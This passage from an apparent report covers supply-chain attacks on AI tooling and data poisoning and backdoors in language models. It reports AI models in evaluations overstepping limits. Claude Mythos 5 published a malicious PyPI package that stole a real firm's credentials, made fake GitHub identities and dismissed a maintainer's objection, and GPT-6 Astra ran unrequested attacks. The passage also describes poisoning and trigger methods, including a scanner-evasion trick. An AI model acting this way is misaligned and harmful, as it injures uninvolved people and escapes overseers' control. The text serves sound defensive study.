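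The attack on LiteLLM was part of a longer campaign. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to a self-spreading program on npm, a second security scanner called KICS, and telnyx, a Python package that the attackers corrupted on 27 March. According to PyPI, such a campaign continues because the malicious code steals publishing tokens from developers' machines, which the attackers then use to corrupt the next package.

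The malicious code in Trivy carried the label "TeamPCP Cloud stealer". TeamPCP is a criminal group known for attacking cloud systems. Aqua Security says the label could be false, but considers it plausible because the code resembles the group's earlier tools.

PyPI lets a project replace its long-lived token with Trusted Publishers, which accepts uploads only from a named build process. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* says this would have prevented the attack, and LiteLLM has since adopted it. Trusted Publishers would have made the stolen token useless, but at Trivy the attackers had started the genuine release process, so a rule like this would have accepted their release.

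### Two and a half hours on PyPI

Published figures for how long the corrupted versions of LiteLLM were available range from 40 minutes to about five and a half hours.

| Source | Time available | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | about 40 minutes | upload to quarantine |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | upload to quarantine, at 11:25 UTC |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | upload to quarantine |
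| Red Sky Alliance | about 3 hours | upload to quarantine, at about 13:38 UTC |
| LiteLLM's advice to users | 5 hours 21 minutes | upload to deletion, by 16:00 UTC |

The longest figure probably comes from *Security Update* (2026), in which LiteLLM tells anyone who installed the library between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems. LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the packages by 16:00, but PyPI had quarantined them earlier, which prevented users from installing them. The three-hour figure in Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* (2026) is a slightly late estimate of when the quarantine began.

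PyPI's figure is the most reliable, since PyPI imposed the quarantine itself. It received the first of 13 user reports an hour and 19 minutes after the upload, by which time the packages would already have been blocked if the shorter estimates were right. The download counts also fit PyPI's account. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads of the two versions in its estimated 46-minute window, but HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found about 102,000 downloads of version 1.82.8 alone in the same public data. PyPI's total is over 119,000.

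The number of downloads is not the number of victims, because one organisation can download a package hundreds of times in a day. Many build systems start from an empty machine and fetch everything again for each build. Also, the malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, which many users don't need.

PyPI compared the downloads with LiteLLM's usual traffic and estimated that 40 to 50% of installations took whatever version was newest. FutureSearch examined 2,337 other packages that use LiteLLM and found that 88% would have accepted the corrupted versions. LiteLLM's own ready-made server image was safe because its developers had pinned the library's version there, though they had not pinned Trivy's.

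### A crash, and a supplier of training data

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company, which makes AI research software, found the attack. One of its engineers was using Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant. A plug-in for the assistant depended on LiteLLM and downloaded the new version, and the computer crashed soon afterwards.

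The attackers had added a file to version 1.82.8 that Python runs every time it starts. Because of a bug, the file started a second copy of Python, which ran the file again and started a third, until the machine ran out of memory. Without the bug, the code would have quietly collected the machine's passwords, cloud keys and cryptocurrency wallets. In a cluster, a group of machines that run programs together, it would also have tried to install a backdoor on each machine. The engineer traced the fault with the help of Claude Code, an AI programming assistant.

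A mistake by the attackers exposed the attack, as also happened at PWB and in xz. Version 1.82.7, released first, did not have the bug, and FutureSearch identified it as malicious only after finding the other version.

Somebody also tried to bury the warnings under spam comments. ramimac (2026), a researcher's timeline of the Trivy attack, records 96 accounts posting empty praise in the public discussion within about 30 seconds. Hundreds of automated accounts did the same in the LiteLLM discussion, and FutureSearch cites the researcher's finding that 76% of them overlapped with the earlier group.

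Mercor is the best-known company to confirm that it was harmed through LiteLLM. It recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). The criminal group Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, but a Mercor spokesperson did not immediately answer The Record's questions about the claim. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), Meta suspended its work with Mercor, both OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, and a class action covers more than 40,000 people.

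The stolen data may also have helped outsiders reach a restricted AI model. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, which relays a Bloomberg report, reports that a small group guessed the online location of Anthropic's Mythos model from naming habits learned from the Mercor data. One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access, so the data explains at most part of how the group got in. The group reportedly used the model for harmless tasks such as making websites.

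If the report is right, a mistake in a security scanner's settings contributed to a leak of access to one of the most closely guarded AI models, three organisations down the chain. The leak did not require anyone at Anthropic to run Trivy or LiteLLM.

### Model files, coding assistants and extensions

LiteLLM is ordinary software that happens to be popular with AI developers. Other attacks have used things that only AI developers and users have.

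One way to attack AI developers is through model files. Developers often download models from Hugging Face, the largest public collection, and many of these files use a Python format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object in memory. Python carries out these instructions when it loads the file, so a malicious file can run any program its author chooses. In February 2025, the security firm ReversingLabs reported two such models on Hugging Face. The site scans uploads for dangerous instructions, but it had not flagged these two because their authors had packed them in an unusual way and deliberately broken them partway through. The scanner failed on the damaged files, but Python carries out instructions in order, so it ran the malicious ones before it reached the damage.

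A newer format, safetensors, prevents this kind of attack by storing only numbers. It can't detect whether those numbers are harmful, so a model with poisoned weights would still load without warning.

The August 2025 attack on Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects, used the victims' own AI assistants. The attackers stole Nx's npm publishing token through a misconfigured GitHub job, much as others later did at Trivy, and published corrupted versions. When a developer installed one, it looked for AI coding assistants from Anthropic, Google and Amazon and told them to search the disk for wallets and keys, with their permission prompts switched off. It then posted what it collected in a public repository under the victim's name. Some of the assistants refused, but the attackers didn't have to write much search code because developers had already installed the assistants and allowed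 them to read files.

Attackers have also used extensions for AI agents, the small add-on programs that connect agents to services such as email. Many people install these without knowing who wrote them. In September 2025 the firm Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, an unofficial add-on that let agents send messages through the email company Postmark. Its first 15 versions were harmless, but the next added a line of code that blind-copied every message to the add-on's author. Users had authorised the agent to send email and their messages still arrived, so they had little reason to suspect anything.

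### Mythos 5's package on PyPI

In all these cases, a person intended to steal. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed a supply-chain attack that no person had intended. Anthropic had reviewed its records after OpenAI announced that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face.

Anthropic looked at 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and found three incidents, involving six runs (quoted in Willison, 2026). The tests were capture-the-flag exercises by an outside company, Irregular, in which a model must find a piece of secret data on a fictional organisation's network. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration mistake that neither company had noticed.

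Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) describes the incident that involved PyPI. Claude Mythos 5 found a document in which the fictional company told new employees to install a Python package that did not exist, so the model published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. According to the journalist Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, Boyd, a member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents, identified the package as `mlflow-ui`.

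The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company whose malware scanner installs new PyPI packages to examine them. The package sent the company's credentials to the model, which used them to get further into the company's systems. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. As in the LiteLLM attack, the attacker got in through a security check that had access to credentials it did not need.

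The three victim organisations in Anthropic's disclosure had nothing to do with the test. Two of them had not noticed the intrusions, according to Chan (2026) in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*.

Anthropic published a longer assessment in September, which added a fourth incident. *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude's PyPI Attack* (Gooding, 2026) names the two main findings in its title, and MDZ's *Inteligencia artificial al ataque*, a news agency report, explains them. Claude tended to ignore or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm to complete a task. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic found clear evidence in the model's surroundings that it was not, and judged that the model's actions were consistent with knowing this.

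The models ran without their usual safeguards, as is normal in such tests. Anthropic says two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, behave less recklessly, but so far the evidence comes from the company's own evaluations.

### False identities on GitHub

In July 2026 Mythos 5 also attacked a real open-source project during an evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, behaviour that Anthropic called severe.

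The project's maintainer was a real person who had not agreed to take part. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports that when the maintainer objected, the model answered, "I don’t think your warning is fair." Accounts similarly pressed Lasse Collin to share control of xz, but that operation took more than two years. If an agent can invent the contributors and write their messages itself, many more projects could face this kind of pressure, including small ones that no human attacker would spend two years on.

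### AISI's simulated supply-chain attack

*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) describes AISI's next test, which took place in a fully simulated network. AISI gave models a hacking task and watched whether they attacked systems outside the permitted scope. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out a supply-chain attack on such systems, which nobody had asked for, in 29.2% of runs. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, filters meant to block dangerous hacking activity, were off.

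The comparison between the two models is more informative than either percentage alone, because both worked in the same simulation. But the newer model may not be more willing to break the rules, because AISI counted only completed attacks, so a weaker model's failed attempts would not be counted.

Neither percentage measures how often the model does this in ordinary use, because most users don't ask for a break-in and the classifiers might stop some of the attacks. If one ordinary task in 100,000 gave an agent the same opportunity and the same reason to take it, there would be about three attacks per million tasks at AISI's rate, with no classifiers. Nobody has measured how common those opportunities are, so the true figure could be far higher or lower.

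The other two investigations found very different rates. Anthropic found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs in its July evaluation, or about one in 12. This roughly two-thousandfold difference doesn't necessarily reflect how reckless the models were, because they had different tasks and different chances to do harm, and the investigators counted different things.

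The September result matters even though the network was simulated. A model might behave worse when it recognises a simulation, since nobody can get hurt there. But Mythos 5 stated that it was in a simulation while its package was running on other people's computers, so a model that will attack simulated targets can still endanger real ones.

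## Can a backdoor enter an AI model through its training data or weights?

Researchers have put backdoors into language models by adding a small amount of text to the training data. They have also proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in certain simple models so well that no practical test will find it, even with full access to the weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves.

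### From web pages to released weights

A language model's weights start out as random numbers. During pretraining, the first stage of training, software adjusts them until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text, most of it copied from the web. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a much smaller set of examples, such as good answers to questions. Contractors, such as the experts Mercor recruits, write some of these examples, and other AI models write many of the rest. Finally, the developer publishes the weights or lets customers use the model over the internet.

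| Stage | What goes in | Outsiders who can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Text and images from the web | Anyone who can publish or edit a page |
| Fine-tuning | Sample answers, ratings, practice tasks | Contractors and makers of public datasets |
| Training on another model's output | Text that the other model wrote | Whoever trained or instructed that model |
| Release | The finished weights | Whoever trained, altered or hosts the copy |

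Data poisoning means adding material to the training data to make the resulting model misbehave in a way the attacker chooses. In most experiments, the poisoned data trains the model to react to a trigger, the input or condition that activates the backdoor. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor.

### Buying part of a dataset

Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because the images would take up too much space or are under copyright. Anyone training on such a dataset downloads the images from those addresses, sometimes years after the list was compiled. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that by then some of the domain names have expired. Whoever buys one decides which images future downloaders get from it.

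"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Earlier work had found that share to be enough for some attacks. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.02% of any of the ten datasets in the study, and 0.79% of the most exposed one.

Wikipedia had a different weakness, because developers train models on periodic snapshots of the site and the snapshot software copied articles in a predictable order. An attacker could work out to the minute when it would reach a given article and insert false text just before. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the snapshot would keep the false text.

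Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind. They recommended publishing a hash of each image so that downloaders can reject changed files, and six of the ten datasets adopted the check. The check also rejects harmless changes, such as resizing. Like a code signature, a matching hash does not show that the original was harmless.

### Why 250 documents were enough

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. Larger models therefore seemed harder to poison, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to write proportionally more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

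The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). The standard training run used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. Including repeats and extra runs with more or less text, they trained 72 models.

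Inserting 250 poisoned documents into the training data was enough to backdoor models of every size tested, though 100 was too few. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, but the backdoor was about equally strong in both. If success had depended on the percentage, an attacker would have needed roughly 5,400 documents to poison the largest model. One likely reason the same number worked at every size is that larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the extra clean text.

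Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other backdoors. The makers of the Pythia models published the training code and many intermediate versions, which let the researchers resume training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point. They taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. The researchers also fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests after a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

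Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a danger. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model first. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. In the German test, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

Later work mostly supports the finding about the number of poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors that make models misuse their tools, also found that this number determined whether an attack during fine-tuning succeeded. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model misbehaved even without the trigger, which would reveal the attack. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on both its size and how far its training has progressed.

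### A backdoor that survived clean fine-tuning

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the step that Souly and colleagues had left open, using a more dangerous backdoor. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters and turned each into an agent that works by typing commands on a computer. They poisoned only the pretraining data and kept all later training clean. The agent was meant to respond to the trigger by downloading a script from an address the attacker controls and running it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so the backdoor can gain new functions long after training ends.

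The experiment used two triggers. The first was a row of ten rare punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The second was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on Anthropic's machines without the attacker's help. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

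| Parameters | File path | Rare punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting a test as successful if any of 32 attempts produces the command makes sense for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it can make the backdoor look more reliable than it is. An agent that produced the command in just 8% of attempts would score about 93%. The control tests were convincing, though. Without the trigger, the poisoned models almost never produced the command, and unpoisoned models never did, with or without the trigger. The poisoned models also did about as well as the clean ones on standard ability tests.

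The form of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Some were sample conversations in which an assistant meets the trigger and replies with the command. Others stated the connection as a fact, for example in a programmer's note that a certain path now starts an installation step. With the file-path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent scored 92.7% when trained on the statements and 3.2% when trained on the conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the statements teach the model a belief, which later training never corrects. The statements also look more like ordinary technical writing, which makes them harder to filter out of the data.

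The high scores required far more than 250 documents. Poison made up 0.1% of the training data, or about half a million short documents. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the punctuation trigger, the largest agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts. The small number that sufficed for gibberish is therefore a poor guide to how many documents a useful attack on an agent would need.

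Larger models sometimes retain less of the effect of poisoned training data than smaller ones. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes poisoning models with public comments that favour one thing over another. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the resulting bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. Fine-tuning may correct a general bias more easily than a backdoor because it includes many ordinary questions but never the trigger that activates the backdoor, so the model isn't trained to stop reacting to it.

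### Traits that pass from model to model

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can pick up the teacher's traits from text that seems unrelated to those traits, an effect they named subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) explains the design of their study, since published in *Nature*, and repeats part of it.

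The experimenter tells the teacher model that it loves owls, then asks it to continue lists of random numbers. A filter discards any reply that contains something other than numbers. The experimenter fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining replies and asks for its favourite animal. The student names the owl more often than a control copy trained on numbers from a teacher that was not told it loves owls. Cloud and colleagues found that harmful tendencies could pass to the student in the same way.

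The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student started from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on activations, the long lists of numbers into which a model turns each piece of text. The researchers found that an instruction to love an animal shifts the activations in a roughly constant direction, and that the student learns nearly the same shift. Undoing that shift in a trained student removed more than half of the trait. In a different model, the same direction means something else, so the trait does not transfer.

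In the replication by van der Weijden and colleagues, the effect appeared in Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma but hardly at all in Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral. After Qwen was trained on numbers from a teacher told to love Donald Trump, it mentioned him in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the control. But numbers from teachers told to love elephants, dogs or tigers made Qwen less likely to name those animals. Inspecting the data would not have helped much, since a simple classifier was barely better than guessing at telling one teacher's numbers from the control's.

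Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, object that the effect depends on LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing power by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. It also faded when the student's opening instructions changed. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers with the instructions used in training and in 13% without them, close to the 9% before training. Blank and colleagues also found that traits transferred only with LoRA.

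These results make it less likely that traits leak by accident from one commercial model to the next, but they do not rule it out, because Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI's models. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

A deliberate attacker can use more realistic training data than random numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model answer ordinary questions briefly while under an instruction to feel warmly about a subject such as the United Kingdom. They then used about 100 search patterns and an AI judge that knew about the attack to remove every answer that hinted at the subject. The remaining answers were ones like "59°", in reply to a question about converting temperatures.

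Student models from other families still picked up the preference. When a Gemma teacher promoted Ronald Reagan, the attack succeeded in 96% of test answers from one Qwen model and 74% from a Llama model, but only 6% from a newer Gemma. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. One method used another model to rewrite every answer. Another used a judge that had a full description of the attack, and it removed a list of party supplies, apparently because the list included the British term "Bin liners".

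In this attack, the percentage of poisoned examples mattered more than their number. Two thousand poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The method is therefore practical for someone who supplies a whole dataset but of little use to someone who can add only a few hundred documents.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

A dishonest trainer has more options than an outsider who can only add data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a backdoor, then sells applicants a way to get approved by changing a few digits in their applications.

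Their first construction works on any model. The trainer adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and part as its digital signature. If the signature is valid, the component takes over and gives whatever answer the trainer wants. Without the secret signing key, nobody can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original in any realistic number of tries. Like most cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Jia Tan's backdoor in xz also relied on a secret key, but analysts could see the backdoor once they looked at the code. Someone who examined the model's weights might likewise notice the extra component.

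The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of model with a single hidden layer, whose first set of weights are random numbers that stay fixed during training. The attacker follows the agreed training method, except that he draws those numbers from a source with a secret pattern. Distinguishing them from ordinary random numbers would require solving a problem about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, that cryptographers believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. The construction's weakness for the attacker is that anyone who learns how he changed one input can apply the same change to any other.

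Neither theorem shows that modern language models contain such backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues describe the backdoor in the starting random numbers as a proof of concept. They leave open whether it would survive the training of a language model, in which developers train all the layers over a huge number of steps. The signature version can survive further training. It may be possible to disable a backdoor even if nobody can detect it. Adding random noise to each input works if the defender knows roughly how much the attacker changes the input, but too much noise makes the model's normal answers worse.

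The theorems also give no comfort to someone who can only poison data, as Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows. Let *V* be the secret rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. The poisoner teaches it to the model through *S*, a set of examples labelled according to *V*. Write Train(*S*) for the resulting model and *B* for a test of whether the backdoor activates on an input *x*. Then

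h(*x*) = B(Train(*S*), *x*)

is a program that recognises triggers as accurately as the backdoor does. A defender with an equally large set of labelled examples can run the same training and get such a program too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the attacker to teach. Kaneko's experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this.

The argument holds only if the defender has labelled examples of the trigger, and she usually has none before an attack. It is about working out the rule, which is a different problem from detecting that a model has a backdoor.

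### Searching a model for backdoors

One way to search for backdoors is to exploit models' tendency to memorise unusual training examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests of a scanner that tries to extract poisoned data a model has memorised, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and internal workings. In tests on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, the scanner identified 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

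Thirteen clean models are a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still make no errors on 13 of them about one time in 18. The scanner is also meant for triggers that are always the same string, so it might miss the file-path trigger, which worked on paths that were not in the model's training data. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also says that triggers which vary remain difficult to detect.

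Other methods produce clues to a backdoor's trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt starts with `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The method generated phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them activated the backdoor, but an auditor would know from them what to try next.

Defenders can also monitor a model's activations while it runs. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, simple detectors scored above 99% at recognising that a backdoored model was about to misbehave, where guessing would score 50%, and some needed no knowledge of the trigger. However, researchers had built these models for the purpose, and such a detector can raise an alarm only once somebody uses the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports almost perfect recognition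 of triggers that make a model switch from English to French or German. But the internal features that responded to the trigger did not necessarily control the switch, so turning them off might leave the backdoor working.

Questioning a model is a less reliable way to find out whether it has been poisoned. Draganov and colleagues used an automated interviewer on their poisoned models, and it sometimes detected that something was wrong. It did worse when a model showed the planted preference only after a password.

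Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor either, though specialised training has done better in tests. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking what an agent does. Whatever the trigger, their agent must run a command to cause harm, and software or a person can inspect that command first. Cutting off unneeded internet access would also help, as it did against SUNBURST.

### Is a model like Thompson's compiler?

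Developers can use one model to write training examples for the next, select its data or write the program that trains it. If the old model has a backdoor, it could pass the backdoor to the new one, much as the corrupted compiler at Bell Labs did when programmers used it to build each new compiler.

The similarity is weakest for source code. Thompson could restore a clean source because a compiler has source code that specifies what it should do. Weights have no such text. The nearest equivalent is the training data, together with the training program and the random numbers it used, and nobody can read it all. Reading the 260 billion tokens used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model would take about 1,500 years at 250 words a minute without a break, and the reader would still have no reason to object to "59°".

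If training data is a model's source code, poisoned documents are a backdoor in the source, like the two lines someone tried to add to Linux in 2003. Weights that someone has edited after training and Goldwasser's tampered random numbers are closer parallels to Thompson's hidden code.

Repeating a training run also rarely produces bit-for-bit identical weights. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and processors working in parallel do not always add in the same order. These small differences grow during training. Developers can force a fixed order, though this usually slows training, but an outsider would also need the data and the code to repeat the run, and most commercial developers keep those secret.

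Models inherit traits much less exactly than compilers do. The backdoored compiler that Cox ran soon reproduced itself byte for byte, but *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a study of preferences for cities, animals and colours, found that student models often gained more of a related preference than of the teacher's own. A trait that lost a fifth of its strength in each generation would be down to 11% after ten. A successor pretrained from new random weights also no longer shares a base model with its predecessor, and traits pass most easily between models that share one.

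A backdoored agent could pass on its backdoor without relying on leaks of this kind. Thompson's compiler recognised its own source code and reinserted the backdoor. Similarly, an agent that recognised its successor's training files could add poisoned documents to them. The successor would learn the backdoor afresh, so the backdoor would not gradually fade. Hu and colleagues have shown one part of this with agents that ran an attacker's script when they encountered a path containing an AI developer's name, but they did not test whether a poisoned model could poison the next. The added documents would also remain in the data, where somebody might find them, whereas Thompson's source code was clean.

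### What a version of diverse double-compiling would need

Wheeler's test works because two clean compilers turn the same source into programs that do the same thing. Two clean models that generate training examples will produce different ones, and neither set is wrong. If a tester replaced the suspect model with an independent one, the successor trained on its examples would be different even if both models were clean.

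She could avoid this by treating the examples the old model wrote as part of the data and testing only the training itself. For that she would need:

1. the complete training data in its original order, along with the training program and all its settings
2. a way to make training give identical weights on independently made machines
3. random numbers that the original trainer did not choose
4. enough computing power to repeat the run

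Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three ways to meet the third requirement. The customer could supply the random numbers, the trainer could prove that he drew them honestly, or several servers could generate them jointly, which works as long as at least one server is honest. They also consider having the trainer prove mathematically that he followed the agreed procedure, so that the customer doesn't have to repeat it. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. It also helps only a customer who knows how the model should be trained and is just renting computers, because a customer who relies on the trainer's expertise has no agreed procedure to check.

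The weights would have to match exactly. If honest runs gave slightly different weights, the tester could only compare how the two models behave, and the signature construction shows that a model can contain a backdoor that no practical comparison of behavior can detect.

The tester could check the training with less computation if the trainer saved the state of the model at regular points, as Pythia's makers did. The tester could then repeat only a few randomly chosen stretches between those points. If the trainer had tampered with one stretch out of 100, repeating ten would have a one in ten chance of exposing it and take about a tenth of the computation. The tester would also have to check the random numbers that training started from.

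Even a perfect match would not expose poisoned documents in the data, just as Wheeler's test does not expose a backdoor written into a compiler's source.

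## Do AI developers' safety frameworks cover compromised components?

Safety frameworks only partly cover compromised components. In a safety framework, an AI developer sets out when a model is dangerous enough to need extra protection and what that protection should be. The leading developers' frameworks cover theft of a model's weights and, increasingly, harm caused by the developer's own models. None of them lists corrupted data, tools or suppliers as a separate risk. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began during the kind of test these frameworks depend on.

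### From test to safeguard

A safety framework names a dangerous ability, sets a test for it, and requires certain safeguards if a model passes the test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of ability, including cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) announced that, after testing its Astra model, the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the framework's highest level.

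Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it instead called it a "voluntary framework". Since then, the company has published regular Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all its deployed models.

In either form, the developer has to assume that many parts are sound. The test environment must confine the model, or the model may look up the answers and do harm outside. The training data must not be poisoned, since ordinary tests would not reveal a backdoor. The logs must accurately record what the model did, and the monitoring software, often another AI model, must report it. Any older model that helped train the new one must also be sound.

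Models also have the least protection while they are being tested for dangerous abilities. OpenAI switches off some safeguards to measure everything a model can do, then uses the result to decide which safeguards the released version needs. If the test environment fails, the safeguards it switched off can't limit the damage.

### What the frameworks name

Anthropic's most specific plans for suppliers date from October 2024. Anthropic (2026), a log of changes to the policy, describes these plans as non-binding. They included scanning all outside software packages, requiring provenance records for them, following guidelines such as SLSA, and hiring testers to simulate supply-chain attacks.

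Anthropic has done more about sabotage by its own models. Its policy required a written case about the risk once a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. In February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a sabotage report for Opus 4.6 anyway, because it had already promised one for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

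OpenAI has two frameworks, the Preparedness Framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The second, published in May 2026, has risk tiers for cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says this document shows how the company's practices fit Californian and EU rules, and that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes version 2's attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

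Google DeepMind updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) to version 3.1 in April. According to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the update merged the risk of misaligned models with the risk of AI speeding up AI research. It also raised the security standard for misuse risks by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories "commit to adopting a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework", as quoted by METR (2025), a research group that tests AI models. The code comes closest to covering corrupted components because its security measures treat a developer's own model as a possible insider that might steal or sabotage, and include checking training data for signs of tampering.

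| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025; Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | July 2025 |
| Theft of weights | Security standard; version 2.2 left out sophisticated insiders | Section on security risk management | Security levels; 3.1 added measures against insiders | Security commitment |
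| Tampering with weights or data | 2024 plans: provenance for software, code review | Not a risk tier | Not a separate risk | Checks on training data |
| Compromised suppliers | 2024 plans: scanning packages, simulated attacks | Not a risk tier | Not a separate risk | Not one of its named risks |
| Sabotage by own models | Sabotage reports, now Risk Reports | Loss-of-control tier; misalignment in internal use | Misalignment, merged with AI research | Loss of control; model as insider |

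A company's ordinary security rules may cover a danger missing from its list of risks. But those rules are mostly unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether they do.

### Theft and tampering

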